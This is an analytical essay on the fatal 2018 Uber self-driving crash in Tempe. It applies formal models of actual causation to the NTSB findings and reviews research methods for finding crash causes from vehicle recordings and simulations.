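The participants in those studies judged invented crashes from a few lines of text. Investigators of the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg knew to within tenths of a second what the car's sensors had detected and where its safety driver was looking. Most of this evidence is in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

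On March 18, 2018, at 9:58 p.m., Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 was approaching in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph. Uber had fitted it with a developmental automated driving system, which had been in control for 19 minutes. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car.

### The last six seconds

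Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. Over the next four seconds, the software kept changing its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left |
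| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and unknown object by turns | stationary and along the left lane by turns |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Each time the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It therefore treated a woman who had been walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object. The software also never treated crossing as a possible goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted a crossing from her speed and direction only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

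At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg, but by 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible. The system then suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the danger was real. Uber had designed it this way because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers. The operator, Vasquez, was supposed to step in, but no alert sounded when the second began. If the danger remained afterward, the system would brake hard only when it could still prevent the collision without decelerating at more than 7 meters per second squared or increasing the deceleration by more than 5 meters per second squared each second. It couldn't, so 0.2 seconds before impact it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

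The one-second delay fails the but-for test. Without it, the car would have had 1.2 seconds to brake, but the system's limit on how quickly braking could increase meant that reaching the maximum permitted braking would have taken 1.4 seconds. Removing the braking limits alone would not have prevented the collision either, since the delay left only 0.2 seconds. Removing both might have prevented it. The tires had enough grip to slow the car at 0.92 g, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 68 feet, and the recorded speeds imply that Herzberg was about 73 feet away when 1.2 seconds remained. (This assumes that the brakes reach full force at once, which real brakes don't.) If removing both would have prevented the collision, the delay and the limits would be a cause only as a pair under the 2015 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition.

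The software's failure as a whole is easier to assess. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which kept an object's history, allowed for jaywalking and no longer suppressed braking. According to Uber, the new version recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and the simulated car stopped in time. This indicates that better software would have saved Herzberg, but it doesn't show which changes would have done so.

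### The operator and the disabled brake

Uber told its operators to watch the road with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake pedal. Vasquez had placed her phone at the bottom of the center console, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that she looked down toward the console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no input at that time.

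The Volvo had come from the factory with its own system for warning the driver of a collision and braking automatically, but that system switched off whenever Uber's was driving. The companies said this was because both systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands.

After the crash, Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations, the car missed her because it slowed enough for her to get out of the way. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

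Volvo chose the variations to cover a range, not according to how likely each was, so 17 out of 20 does not amount to an 85 percent probability. The simulation also assumed perfect sensors, whereas Uber's own radars might have interfered with the Volvo system if Uber had simply left it on. The relevant intervention is therefore to leave the brake on and fix the interference, which Uber had done by December 2018. Volvo had an interest in a good result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, got a similar one on a closed course with a real XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either stopped short of the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. It seems likely that a working Volvo brake would have saved Herzberg's life, and somewhat less certain that it would have prevented any contact.

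### Probable cause and a guilty plea

Congress requires the NTSB to determine the "probable cause" of accidents. The NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and federal law bars its reports from being used as evidence in civil suits for damages. It found that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip.

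The board then listed as contributing factors that Uber's self-driving division had inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of its operators, and no adequate means of countering *automation complacency*, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The board also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, with methamphetamine in her blood, and insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing by Arizona's transportation department.

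Before the board finished, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" in a letter of March 4, 2019. The police had called the crash "entirely avoidable" (Insurance Journal, 2019), and the investigation of Vasquez continued. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide on September 15, 2020 (Houck, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*). She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023). Under the plea agreement, the offense would become a misdemeanor if she completed probation (ABC15, *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*).

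Because the charge was changed from negligent homicide to endangerment, the plea left actual causation undecided. To convict someone of negligent homicide, prosecutors must prove that the defendant caused a death. Endangerment requires only that the defendant recklessly exposed another person to a substantial risk of death or injury.

### Kacianka and Pretschner's model

Kacianka and Pretschner use the Tempe crash to show how a car's design affects who can be held accountable for a collision. Their variables are true or false:

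- U: Uber influences the software or the emergency brake
- V: Volvo's emergency brake is enabled
- D: the safety driver tries to change the car's course
- S: Uber's software tries to change it
- E: the emergency brake tries to change it
- T: the car takes evasive action
- P: the car hits the pedestrian

Outside variables set U, V and D. For a car in which the human can always take over, the other equations amount to

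S = U
E = V AND (NOT U)
T = S OR E OR D
P = NOT T

The problem is that U represents both whether Uber has switched off Volvo's brake and whether Uber's software acts. In Tempe, Uber had switched off the brake, which requires U = 1, but its software failed to act, which requires U = 0. No context can represent both. If U is 1, the software acts and the car avoids the pedestrian. If U is 0 and Volvo's brake is enabled, the brake acts and the car avoids her too. The model therefore excludes any collision when V = 1.

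The only context that produces a collision is the one in which U, V and D are all 0, and this is the context that Kacianka and Pretschner use. Setting V to 1 then gives

E = 1 AND 1 = 1
T = 0 OR 1 OR 0 = 1
P = 0

so Volvo comes out as a but-for cause, along with Uber and the safety driver. Kacianka and Pretschner had earlier excluded Volvo on the ground that Uber always disables its brake. That is true in their equations only when U is 1. (Their printed calculation also contains a few wrong truth values, but these don't affect the result.)

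Volvo's engineers would have reason to object to being counted as a cause, since the brake they supplied worked. The model counts them as one because its only way to represent an inactive brake alongside inactive software is to suppose that Volvo never enabled the brake.

### The crash with separate variables

The repair is to give each event its own variable. Let F = 1 if Volvo fitted a working emergency brake, X = 1 if Uber switched it off, and E = 1 if it acts. Let S = 1 if Uber's software brakes in time, H = 1 if the operator does, and C = 1 if the car hits Herzberg. Then

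E = F AND (NOT X)
C = (NOT S) AND (NOT E) AND (NOT H)

In Tempe, F and X were 1 and S and H were 0. This gives E = 1 AND 0 = 0 and C = 1 AND 1 AND 1 = 1, a collision. Changing one variable at a time gives

X = 0: E = 1, so C = 1 AND 0 AND 1 = 0
S = 1: C = 0 AND 1 AND 1 = 0
H = 1: C = 1 AND 1 AND 0 = 0
F = 0: E = 0, so C = 1 AND 1 AND 1 = 1

Uber's disabling of the brake, the software's failure to brake and the operator's failure to brake are each but-for causes, but Volvo's fitting of the brake is not. Volvo had also made it possible for Uber's system to switch the brake off. If Uber could not have switched it off without Volvo's help, that help was a but-for cause too. However, giving that help is a different act from the one in Kacianka and Pretschner's model, and an investigator would ask different questions about it.

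Uber's oversight belongs further back. Let O = 1 if Uber regularly checks whether its operators are watching the road, and let a = 1 if this operator would watch and react in time even without checks. Then

H = O OR a

With O and a both 0, H is 0 and the car hits Herzberg. If O were 1, H would be 1 and C would be 0, so the lack of oversight is a but-for cause too. The operator's failure, which is closer to the crash, is still a but-for cause, because setting H to 1 directly also prevents the collision.

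The new equation is less certain than the others because it assumes that checks would have worked on Vasquez. Some evidence supports this assumption. Although Uber seldom looked at the recordings from its operator-facing cameras, it caught 18 operators using their phones between April 2017 and February 2018, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. If Vasquez behaved on earlier trips as she did on the last one, a supervisor who had watched a few of them might have retrained or replaced her. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had watched any.

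In Kacianka and Pretschner's second design, the machine can override the human. But their equations for it, S = U OR D and T = S OR E, produce the same outcome as the first design in every context, because the driver's command always takes effect. They acknowledge that a real override would need a different model. One could replace H in the equation for C with H AND M, where M = 1 if the machine accepts the human's command. If M were 0, braking by the operator would have made no difference.

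In the third design, where the human has no influence on the car, H drops out of the rebuilt equation:

C = (NOT S) AND (NOT E)

In such a car, Vasquez's inattention could not have been a cause. Neither could the oversight of operators, because it could affect the crash only through her. That leaves the software's failure and the disabled brake.

### What justified the ranking

The board's statement of probable cause does not name either of those two failures. It covers them only to the extent that they resulted from poor risk assessment, which it does name. The table compares that statement with the but-for test.

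| Factor | But-for cause of the collision? | Place in the board's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Operator not watching the road | yes, if watching would have made her brake in time | probable cause |
| Poor oversight of operators | yes, if checks would have kept her attentive | contributing factor |
| Herzberg crossing at that moment | yes | further contributing factor |
| Arizona's weak oversight | only if a review would have changed Uber's testing | further contributing factor |
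| Software failing to brake | yes | not named |
| Volvo's brake switched off | probably | not named |

The but-for test doesn't rank causes, so the board must have used another standard, which it did not define. Several standards of normality are candidates. If the standard is whether someone broke a rule, Vasquez ranks high, since Arizona law forbids drivers to watch television and Uber dismissed operators for using a phone. No federal standard required automatic braking, so Uber broke none by disabling it. But Herzberg also broke the law by crossing where she did, and the board listed her only among the further factors. Vasquez's behavior was close to normal statistically, and the board itself called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

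A more convincing standard is the job each part of the system had. Uber's software was experimental, and everyone expected it to make mistakes. The operator was there to catch them, much as the one doctor assigned to a patient was there to treat him. This explains why the operator's failure ranks above the software's, but not why it ranks above Uber's oversight, because someone at Uber had the job of supervising the operators.

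The board also worded its findings differently for different failures. It concluded that Vasquez's distraction "led to her failure to detect the pedestrian in time", which is a claim about this crash. It concluded that switching off the Volvo's automatic brake had removed a layer of redundancy and increased the risks of testing on public roads. That is a type claim, which would be true even if this crash had not happened. The board used similar wording about the software, which was designed not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable. Yet it also had evidence about this crash, including the Volvo simulation, and wrote in its analysis that some of Uber's later changes could have directly affected the outcome. The board's statement of probable cause does not mention that the Volvo's automatic brake would probably have saved Herzberg if it had been on.

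The ranking didn't determine what the board wanted changed, either. The board issued six recommendations: two to the federal road safety agency, two to Arizona, one to an association of state motor vehicle administrators and one to Uber. In all of them, it asked institutions to manage the risks of testing, including inattentive operators. The contributing factors were more useful for prevention than the probable cause.

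### Would an attentive operator have stopped the car?

In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green, a human-factors specialist who has worked as an expert witness, agrees with most of the board's analysis but is astonished by its conclusion. He points out that the board explained at length why people can't stay alert while supervising reliable automation, and then named the person Uber had put in that position. Vasquez had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Green thinks Uber had far more time, knowledge and money to prevent the crash than Vasquez did, and that Herzberg, who could see the headlights and wait, also had a better opportunity to prevent it.

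Green suspects that the board follows an old convention in transportation safety, which treats the cause closest to the accident as the probable cause and anything more remote as a contributing factor. He rightly notes that the convention doesn't fit the result, since the software failed in the same few seconds as Vasquez, and Herzberg was walking into the car's path. His evidence that the board is generally biased is weaker. He cites a review of 27 of its investigations in which a human was the cause in 26, but some human could have prevented almost any accident, so even an unbiased board might find a human cause in nearly every case. To show bias, he would need to look at which other causes the board found and how it ranked them.

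Green goes further and concludes that looking away "had no effect on the outcome". This is a claim about actual causation, and it reveals a gap in the rebuilt model. H stands for braking in time, which by definition would have prevented the collision, but the board named a failure to watch the road. If Vasquez would have reacted too slowly even while watching the road, her distraction was not a but-for cause.

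Evidence suggests that people supervising automated cars react slowly. Green's *Death By Uber 3* describes a simulator study in which a vehicle approached from the left. People driving manually responded in about 0.9 seconds, while people supervising an automated car took about 2.4 seconds. In another study, the automation braked for every crossing pedestrian until it missed one, and most of the supervised cars then hit that pedestrian. When the automation had missed some pedestrians earlier, supervisors stayed alert and avoided the collision.

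The NTSB started its calculation where the car came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds before the impact and about 243 feet from Herzberg's path. It concluded that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds. By that standard, a response time of 2.4 seconds is too long. But the board seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop from the time to impact, and a braking car covers only about half the distance it would at its original speed. Braking at 0.92 g from 44 mph, the car stops in about 70 feet, which leaves 173 feet, or roughly 2.7 seconds, to respond. Volvo's simulation also suggests there was more time than the board allowed, since braking that began 1.4 seconds before the impact was usually enough.

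A supervisor who was looking at the road would have had a chance even with slow reactions, but little time to spare. The simulator study did not involve a dark road or a pedestrian in dark clothes, and the police officer who spotted a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet was driving at 5 mph and knew that someone would be there. These facts favor Green. But a supervisor who braked a little too late would still have hit Herzberg at a lower speed. Green also concedes that the odds of avoiding the collision, though very low in his view, would have been higher if Vasquez had been looking ahead, which is incompatible with her distraction having "no effect". Her distraction probably made a difference to whether Herzberg survived, but the evidence for this is not obviously better than the evidence about the disabled brake.

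### Crumple zones and failures of control

Vasquez was in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. Kacianka and Pretschner write that a manufacturer may like to keep a human in the loop because the machine can then make wrong decisions without the manufacturer being clearly accountable.

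Elish's concept describes how people distribute blame and doesn't imply that the human played no causal role. Vasquez could have taken over at any moment, so she had more control than a passenger would have. The concept fits the Tempe crash because several failures were necessary for it, but only hers led to a conviction.

Nancy Leveson, the engineer behind STPA, objects more generally to naming the causes of single events. She sees accidents in complex systems as failures of control, in which nobody enforced the limits within which the system was safe, often because of the mismatches between controllers that STPA looks for. Investigators who trace a chain of events backward have to stop somewhere, and where they stop depends partly on what they are looking for. If they stop at an operator, the organization can replace that person and leave the conditions for the next accident in place.

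Tempe fits this description well, because each of the three defenses was inactive while another was supposed to be working. Volvo's brake was off because Uber's system was driving. Uber's system limited its braking in an emergency because the operator was supposed to act. The operator was watching television, presumably because the system had handled the route so many times before. Feedback that could have corrected this was also missing. The software didn't alert the operator that it could not identify the object ahead, and Uber rarely watched its recordings of operators. In the autumn of 2017, Uber had also removed the second person from its test cars, which allowed it to put more cars on the road.

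All of these are decisions, and a variable can represent a decision, as O already does. An investigator can add one variable for the second operator and another for an alert, and ask whether a different value of each would have prevented the crash. An alert at the start of the one-second delay would have come 1.2 seconds before the impact. Vasquez needed about a second after looking up just to begin steering, so this alert would almost certainly have been too late, and its absence fails the but-for test. Uber's later monitoring system sounds a chime when an operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. Vasquez could hardly have watched television for the whole trip with such a system, so its absence is a much better candidate for a cause.

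Investigators sometimes describe causes too imprecisely for this procedure. A modeler can't set "inadequate safety culture" to a definite alternative value, but can do so for "nobody reviewed the recordings." The models used here also have to represent feedback without loops. If uneventful trips make an operator less attentive, and her inattention affects later trips, the modeler has to use separate variables for each trip.

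Leveson's objection is therefore stronger against singling out one probable cause than against actual causation, which does not limit how many causes there are or how far back they lie. But part of the objection still holds, because definitions of actual causation start from an outcome, and bad control often does not lead to an accident. About 23 minutes before the crash, on her first lap of the route, Vasquez looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same section of Mill Avenue. There was no collision for an investigator to explain, even though Volvo's automatic emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system drove and nobody was checking on the operator then either.

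## Finding causes from vehicle recordings and simulation

The equations for the Tempe crash are short enough to solve by hand, but nobody could have written them from the wreck alone. The NTSB knew from the car's logs what the sensors had detected and when. Volvo simulated the last seconds with its own automatic braking switched on, and Uber simulated them with newer software. Someone then had to decide whether each simulated outcome differed from the real one in a way that mattered. Any investigator who wants to compute an actual cause also needs records that fix the context, a model or simulator to rerun with changes, and a rule for what counts as the same crash.

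### Records that fix the context

Most new cars carry an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data when the airbags fire or the speed changes abruptly. The US rule for these recorders long required 5 seconds of data from before the crash, sampled twice a second. In December 2024 the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, raised this to 20 seconds, sampled ten times a second, for future vehicles. The required data include the car's speed, the position of the accelerator and whether the brake was on. In Tempe, such a recorder would have shown that the car hardly slowed down, but not that the software had classified Herzberg at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object.

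The UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires a separate record of when the automated system started and stopped, when it prompted the driver to take over, and when it began an emergency maneuver. This record helps to establish whether the person or the system was driving, which an ordinary event recorder may not show.

Under an order that NHTSA issued in 2021 and amended in 2025, companies must also report certain crashes in which an automated driving system or level 2 driver assistance was operating within 30 seconds of the impact. They must report the most serious crashes within five days. Each report gives the place, speed, weather, injuries and a short account of what happened. NHTSA can use these reports to decide which crashes to look into, but they don't contain enough detail to rerun a crash in simulation.

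For a rerun, investigators need the detailed logs that the company keeps: sensor data, the objects the software detected, the paths it predicted for them, its plans, and the commands it sent to the brakes and steering. If any of these is missing, investigators have to reconstruct it or do without it.

### What counts as the same crash

An investigator using structural equations changes the value of one variable and recalculates the others. Nobody can write a usable equation by hand for a car steered by a neural network, so a simulator must replace the equation. Elimelech and colleagues simulate a car on a track with round obstacles. Each obstacle has a variable that is 1 if the obstacle is present and 0 if it is removed. The outcome variable is 1 if rerunning the simulation produces the same crash as the original.

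Elimelech and colleagues count two crashes as the same if the car hits the same obstacle. In one example, they remove the second obstacle and the car still crashes, but into a different obstacle further along. If any crash counted as the same, the second obstacle would seem irrelevant to the original crash, which could not have happened without it. Requiring the car's whole path to be the same would be too strict, because removing almost anything shifts the path a little, so hardly any rerun would qualify.

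The Volvo simulation of the Tempe crash also needs such a rule. If the outcome is "the car hits Herzberg", the disabled brake fails the but-for test in the three variations that still ended in a slow collision. If the outcome is "the car kills Herzberg", it probably passes in all 20 variations.

Elimelech and colleagues also restrict what can count as a cause. They treat the shape of the track as part of the context, so their method can't identify a sharp bend as the cause of a crash. They exclude obstacles that the car had not observed, since these can't have influenced its steering. But they leave those obstacles on the track during the search, because a car that avoids the first crash may run into them.

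### Why exact computation is hard

Even with perfect records and a perfect model, the search for causes can take too long. To test one candidate cause under the 2015 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, an investigator may have to try every possible subset of the other variables, holding the variables in each subset at their actual values. Thirty such variables have more than a billion subsets.

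A cleverer method might avoid trying them all, but Halpern proves that no method can be fast in every case unless a very large family of other problems is easy too. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a causal question. The puzzle is a formula with variables X1 to Xn, each 0 or 1, and the task is to find out whether any choice of values makes it true. Halpern builds this model:

X0 = u
Xi = X0, for each i from 1 to n
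Y = X0 AND (the formula)

In the context u = 0, every variable is 0. Setting X0 to 1 also sets every other Xi to 1, except for those that the investigator freezes at 0. The investigator can therefore produce any combination of values for X1 to Xn by choosing which to freeze, so X0 = 0 is a cause of Y = 0 exactly when some combination makes the formula true. For example, if the formula is "X1 or X2, but not both", freezing only X2 makes it true. A program that always found causes quickly could therefore also quickly decide whether any such formula can be made true, and nobody has found a way to do that.

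Problems of this kind are called NP-complete. Checking a proposed answer is quick (here, by solving the equations once), but no known method always finds an answer quickly. The older versions of the definition are harder because their safeguard adds a check. For any proposed set of changes, the investigator must confirm that the outcome still occurs under every way of returning other variables to their actual values. This puts the problem in a class called Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP.

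If a cause may consist of several events, the investigator must also show that no smaller subset of them meets the definition. This task combines an "is there a solution?" question with an "is there no solution?" question, and the complexity classes for such combinations are D₁ᵖ and, one level up, D₂ᵖ. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) proved the results for the 2005 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition.

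| Version | Is this single event a cause? | Is this set of events a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Σ₂ᵖ-complete; NP-complete if every variable has only two values | the same, since every cause is a single event |
| 2005 | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even if every variable has only two values | D₂ᵖ-complete |
| 2015 | NP-complete | D₁ᵖ-complete |

These results describe the worst case, and many real models are much easier. *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (2019) uses a SAT solver, a program built for logic puzzles like the one in Halpern's proof. With 30 variables, trying every combination was already impractical, but the solver answered in a millisecond. It handled models of more than 4,000 variables within seconds. *From Checking to Inference* (Ibrahim and Pretschner, 2020) reports answers in seconds for more than 8,000 variables and gives a method for finding a cause without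 first specifying a candidate to test.

Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025) write in *Searching for Actual Causes* that most practical algorithms return only the shortest cause. A crash investigator would want to know the others as well. Their own algorithm approximates the full set of causes in polynomial time, so its running time grows moderately with the size of the model, and the user can trade speed against precision. It also works when variables have more than two values.

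The solvers need equations, though, which a fault tree can supply but which are hard to get from a neural network that steers from laser scans. For such a car, testing each combination requires a simulation, and running a billion simulations is infeasible. Researchers have tried to avoid running so many by working from the recording alone, comparing existing runs, or carefully choosing which simulations to run.

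### Looking for errors in a recording

*ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that works from the recording alone, examining the messages that the parts of a driving system exchanged before a crash. The team tested it on Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. A test generator ran 1,260 simulated trips over two days, and 131 ended in an accident. The team kept 110 of these, leaving out crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind or the car had already stopped at its destination.

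In the first stage, the program shortens the recording. It divides it into frames of 0.08 seconds and describes each by the map, the surrounding traffic and the car's current plan. It then groups similar frames into segments and drops the segments that mostly had nothing to collide with and no junction, crosswalk or stop sign nearby. This removed 62 percent of the frames before the accident, cutting one recording from 17 seconds to 4, and kept 94 percent of the critical frames.

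In the second stage, the program looks for risky moments, using rules from California's driver handbook and traffic laws. One rule, for example, counts any decision to overtake at a junction as improper. For each risky moment, it compares the car's plan with what the other vehicles really did next, which it knows from the rest of the recording. It then checks for five kinds of error, in this order:

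1. The software had marked the other vehicle as one to ignore.
2. The plan was safe if the other vehicle moved as predicted, but not as it really moved.
3. A bad decision, such as overtaking, led the car into danger.
4. The decision was reasonable, but the planned speed left too little room.
5. The plan was safe, but the car did not follow it, for instance because it skidded.

The program found at least one error in 103 of the 110 accidents. The other seven were minor scrapes. It found a wrong trajectory prediction 51 times and an unsafe speed plan 67 times. It also found that the car had gone out of control in all 103, because every accident took place in rain or snow. Some of these cars would surely have crashed on a dry road as well, so the skid was not a but-for cause of those accidents. The program cannot identify which accidents these were because it does not rerun them.

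Sun and colleagues then put eight known faults into Apollo, one at a time, and collected 1,206 more accidents. If one error lasted much longer than the others, they counted it as the main cause. By that measure, the program was right in 96 percent of the accidents with a prediction fault and 86 percent of those with a planning fault. When it failed, several closely connected errors had often occurred at once.

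These are good results for finding an error, but duration is a doubtful sign of causation, since an error can be harmless or fatal however long it lasts. A fault put into the software also didn't necessarily cause the crash that followed, because unmodified Apollo had crashed on about one trip in ten. Rerunning each accident without the fault would settle this, and would be feasible because the accidents were simulated.

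The method also depends on what the system records. Sun and colleagues applied it to Autoware, another driving system, whose messages had no fields for an object's priority or the car's driving decisions. They filled in default values, and the program could no longer find errors of those two kinds.

Still, investigators may have only a recording. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a workflow for heavy vehicles that uses only the recording of the incident, so engineers don't have to reconstruct the scene. "Hypotheses" seems the right word for the output of such methods, which investigators can use to decide which interventions to try first.

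### Comparing thousands of runs

Another way to avoid new simulations is to search a large collection of old ones. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement* (Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2024) does this for the simulated controllers of a lunar lander, an F-16 and a small car that has to rock its way out of a valley. None of them drives on a road, but the method needs only recorded runs, which could come from any vehicle.

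The method translates the Halpern–Pearl conditions into statements about runs. There must be one run in which the suspected decision occurs and failure follows, and another in which neither occurs. In every run that resembles the first in the relevant variables, the decision must lead to failure. The program looks for a decision that meets all three conditions.

One example is enough for each of the first two conditions, so the program starts with a small sample of runs and adds more only if it doesn't find one. For the third condition, it has to consider every run, so it simplifies the model by merging similar states. The simplified model allows every run that the real model allows, and some that the real model doesn't. If the decision always leads to failure in the simplified model, it must also do so in the real one. If it doesn't, the counterexample may come from the merging, so the program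 makes the simplified model more precise and tries again.

With the simplification, the program processed 80,000 runs of the lunar lander in less than 250 seconds. A general-purpose constraint solver without the simplification reached the 1,200-second limit at 20,000 runs, and a plain database search reached it at 55,000.

In one pair of runs, the landers had drifted equally far left of the landing pad. One fired its left engine, moved back to the right and landed. The other fired its main engine and missed the pad. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour conclude that firing the main engine was the actual cause of the failure.

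That may well be right, but two different neural networks flew these landers, and they may also have acted differently afterward. In the F-16 example, the failed flight begins with a throttle setting of 0.64 and the successful one with 0, and Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour name the first setting as the cause. But at the second step, the failed flight goes to full throttle and raises the nose steeply, while the other continues gently. Perhaps the failed flight could still have succeeded with a gentler second step. To test whether the first setting caused the failure, one would have to change only that setting and let the same controller continue, and a collection of old runs may not contain that flight.

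Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour say that they look for causes only within the runs they are given. They also leave out the requirement that a cause contain nothing unnecessary, so their program could in principle return a real cause together with an irrelevant event, such as dropping a cigarette and sneezing.

### Searching for the obstacles behind a crash

Elimelech and colleagues run new simulations but try to limit how many they run. They collected 32 simulated crashes, eight each with 6, 9, 12 and 15 obstacles on the track. For each crash, they looked for the smallest set of obstacles that would produce the same crash with all the others removed.

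An exhaustive search runs one simulation for every subset of the obstacles that the car observed. The guided search first runs a fixed number of sample simulations with obstacles removed at random, and uses the results to estimate each obstacle's degree of responsibility. These estimates are used only to order the search. The search then starts with an empty track and adds obstacles in that order until the original crash happens again. Finally, it tries to shrink the resulting set. The table gives the median number of simulation runs, including the samples.

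| Obstacles on the track | Exhaustive | Guided, 100 samples | Guided, 200 samples | Guided, 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 137 | 237 | 337 |
| 9 | 192 | 177 | 342 | 442 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 621 | 335 | 435 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 1,261 | 399 | 435 |

With 6 obstacles there are only 64 subsets, so the samples alone cost more than trying everything. With 15 obstacles, 200 samples reduce the work by about two thirds, but 100 samples make it slightly worse than an exhaustive search. They give a poor ranking, so the first set to reproduce the crash is large and takes long to shrink. (The exhaustive figure of 1,152 is far below the 32,768 subsets of 15 obstacles because the cars crashed before observing all of them. It is the average of 2⁸ and 2¹¹, so the two middle crashes apparently involved 8 and 11 observed obstacles.)

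The guided search found sets as small as those from the exhaustive search, with a median of three obstacles on the tracks with the most obstacles. Without the final shrinking step, it needed only 207 runs on those tracks, but the median set had between seven and eight obstacles, more than twice as many as necessary.

These sets tell an engineer how to reproduce a crash, but not how to prevent it. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* therefore separates two kinds of explanation. A *sufficient explanation* is a minimal set of obstacles that produces the crash on an otherwise empty track. A *necessary explanation* is a minimal set whose removal from the full track prevents it. In the paper's example, the car hits obstacle 6:

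| Obstacles on the track | Same crash? |
|---|---|
| all | yes |
| only 3, 5 and 6 | yes |
| only 1, 5 and 6 | yes |
| all except 3 | yes |
| all except 1 | yes |
| all except 1 and 3 | no |
| only 1 and 3 | no |

Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are a sufficient explanation of the crash, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. An engineer who knew only the first explanation might remove obstacle 3 and expect the car to get through, but obstacles 1, 5 and 6 would still make it crash. Removing both 1 and 3 prevents the crash, so together they are a necessary explanation, although they could not produce the crash by themselves.

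The same relationship held between the rain and the drinking on Halpern's hill, which were a cause only as a pair under the 2015 definition. In these models no obstacle depends on another, so holding the other obstacles fixed changes nothing, and the necessary explanations are exactly the actual causes under that definition. Someone who asks what caused the crash is therefore asking for a necessary explanation. A sufficient explanation describes a different scene that ends the same way. It is more like a minimal cut set in a fault tree, and is useful for building new tests.

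Removing obstacle 6 would also prevent this crash, since the car can't hit something that isn't there. That finding is of little use, so the experiments kept the obstacle that the car hit. They covered 15 track designs in two simulators, with 15 to 19 obstacles and 100 crashes per design. The guided search needed between 5 and about 78 percent fewer runs than the exhaustive search, depending on the setting. On the hardest track, which was short and narrow with 19 obstacles, the exhaustive search took 3,169 runs and the guided search took 2,305. Both searches are meant to stop at the first success, and there are only 987 ways to remove one, two or three of the 18 movable obstacles. Removing three obstacles was therefore not enough to prevent the crash in some of these scenes.

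### Moving an obstacle instead of removing it

On a road, it matters more whether a parked van would have been harmless half a meter further from the junction than whether removing it would have prevented the crash. In *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026) therefore let obstacles move, and they prefer causes for which a small change would have prevented the crash. An obstacle scores 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance from the original scene to the nearest crash-free scene that involves moving that obstacle.

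In their example, removing any one of obstacles 0, 5, 7, 8 and 9 prevents the crash, so the older method scores all five at 1. With distances, estimated from 200 random samples, they differ:

| Obstacle | Score | Distance d |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 1.63 |
| 0 | 0.36 | 1.78 |

(The distances in the last column follow from the scores. The length and width of the track each count as 1, and d combines the movements of all obstacles that moved.) A slight shift involving obstacle 8 was enough, while obstacle 0 mattered only in scenes that differed a lot from the original. Across the same 15 track designs, now with 10 to 14 obstacles, the new scores consistently led to an explanation in fewer runs than the old ones.

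In the same example, obstacles 7, 8 and 9 produce the crash on an otherwise empty track, yet removing obstacle 0 from the full track prevents it. So the remaining obstacles must prevent the crash when obstacle 0 is absent. An ordinary fault tree can't represent this, because it contains no negation. The example also shows that it is risky to guess the result of one rerun from the results of others.

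### Chance, and people who react

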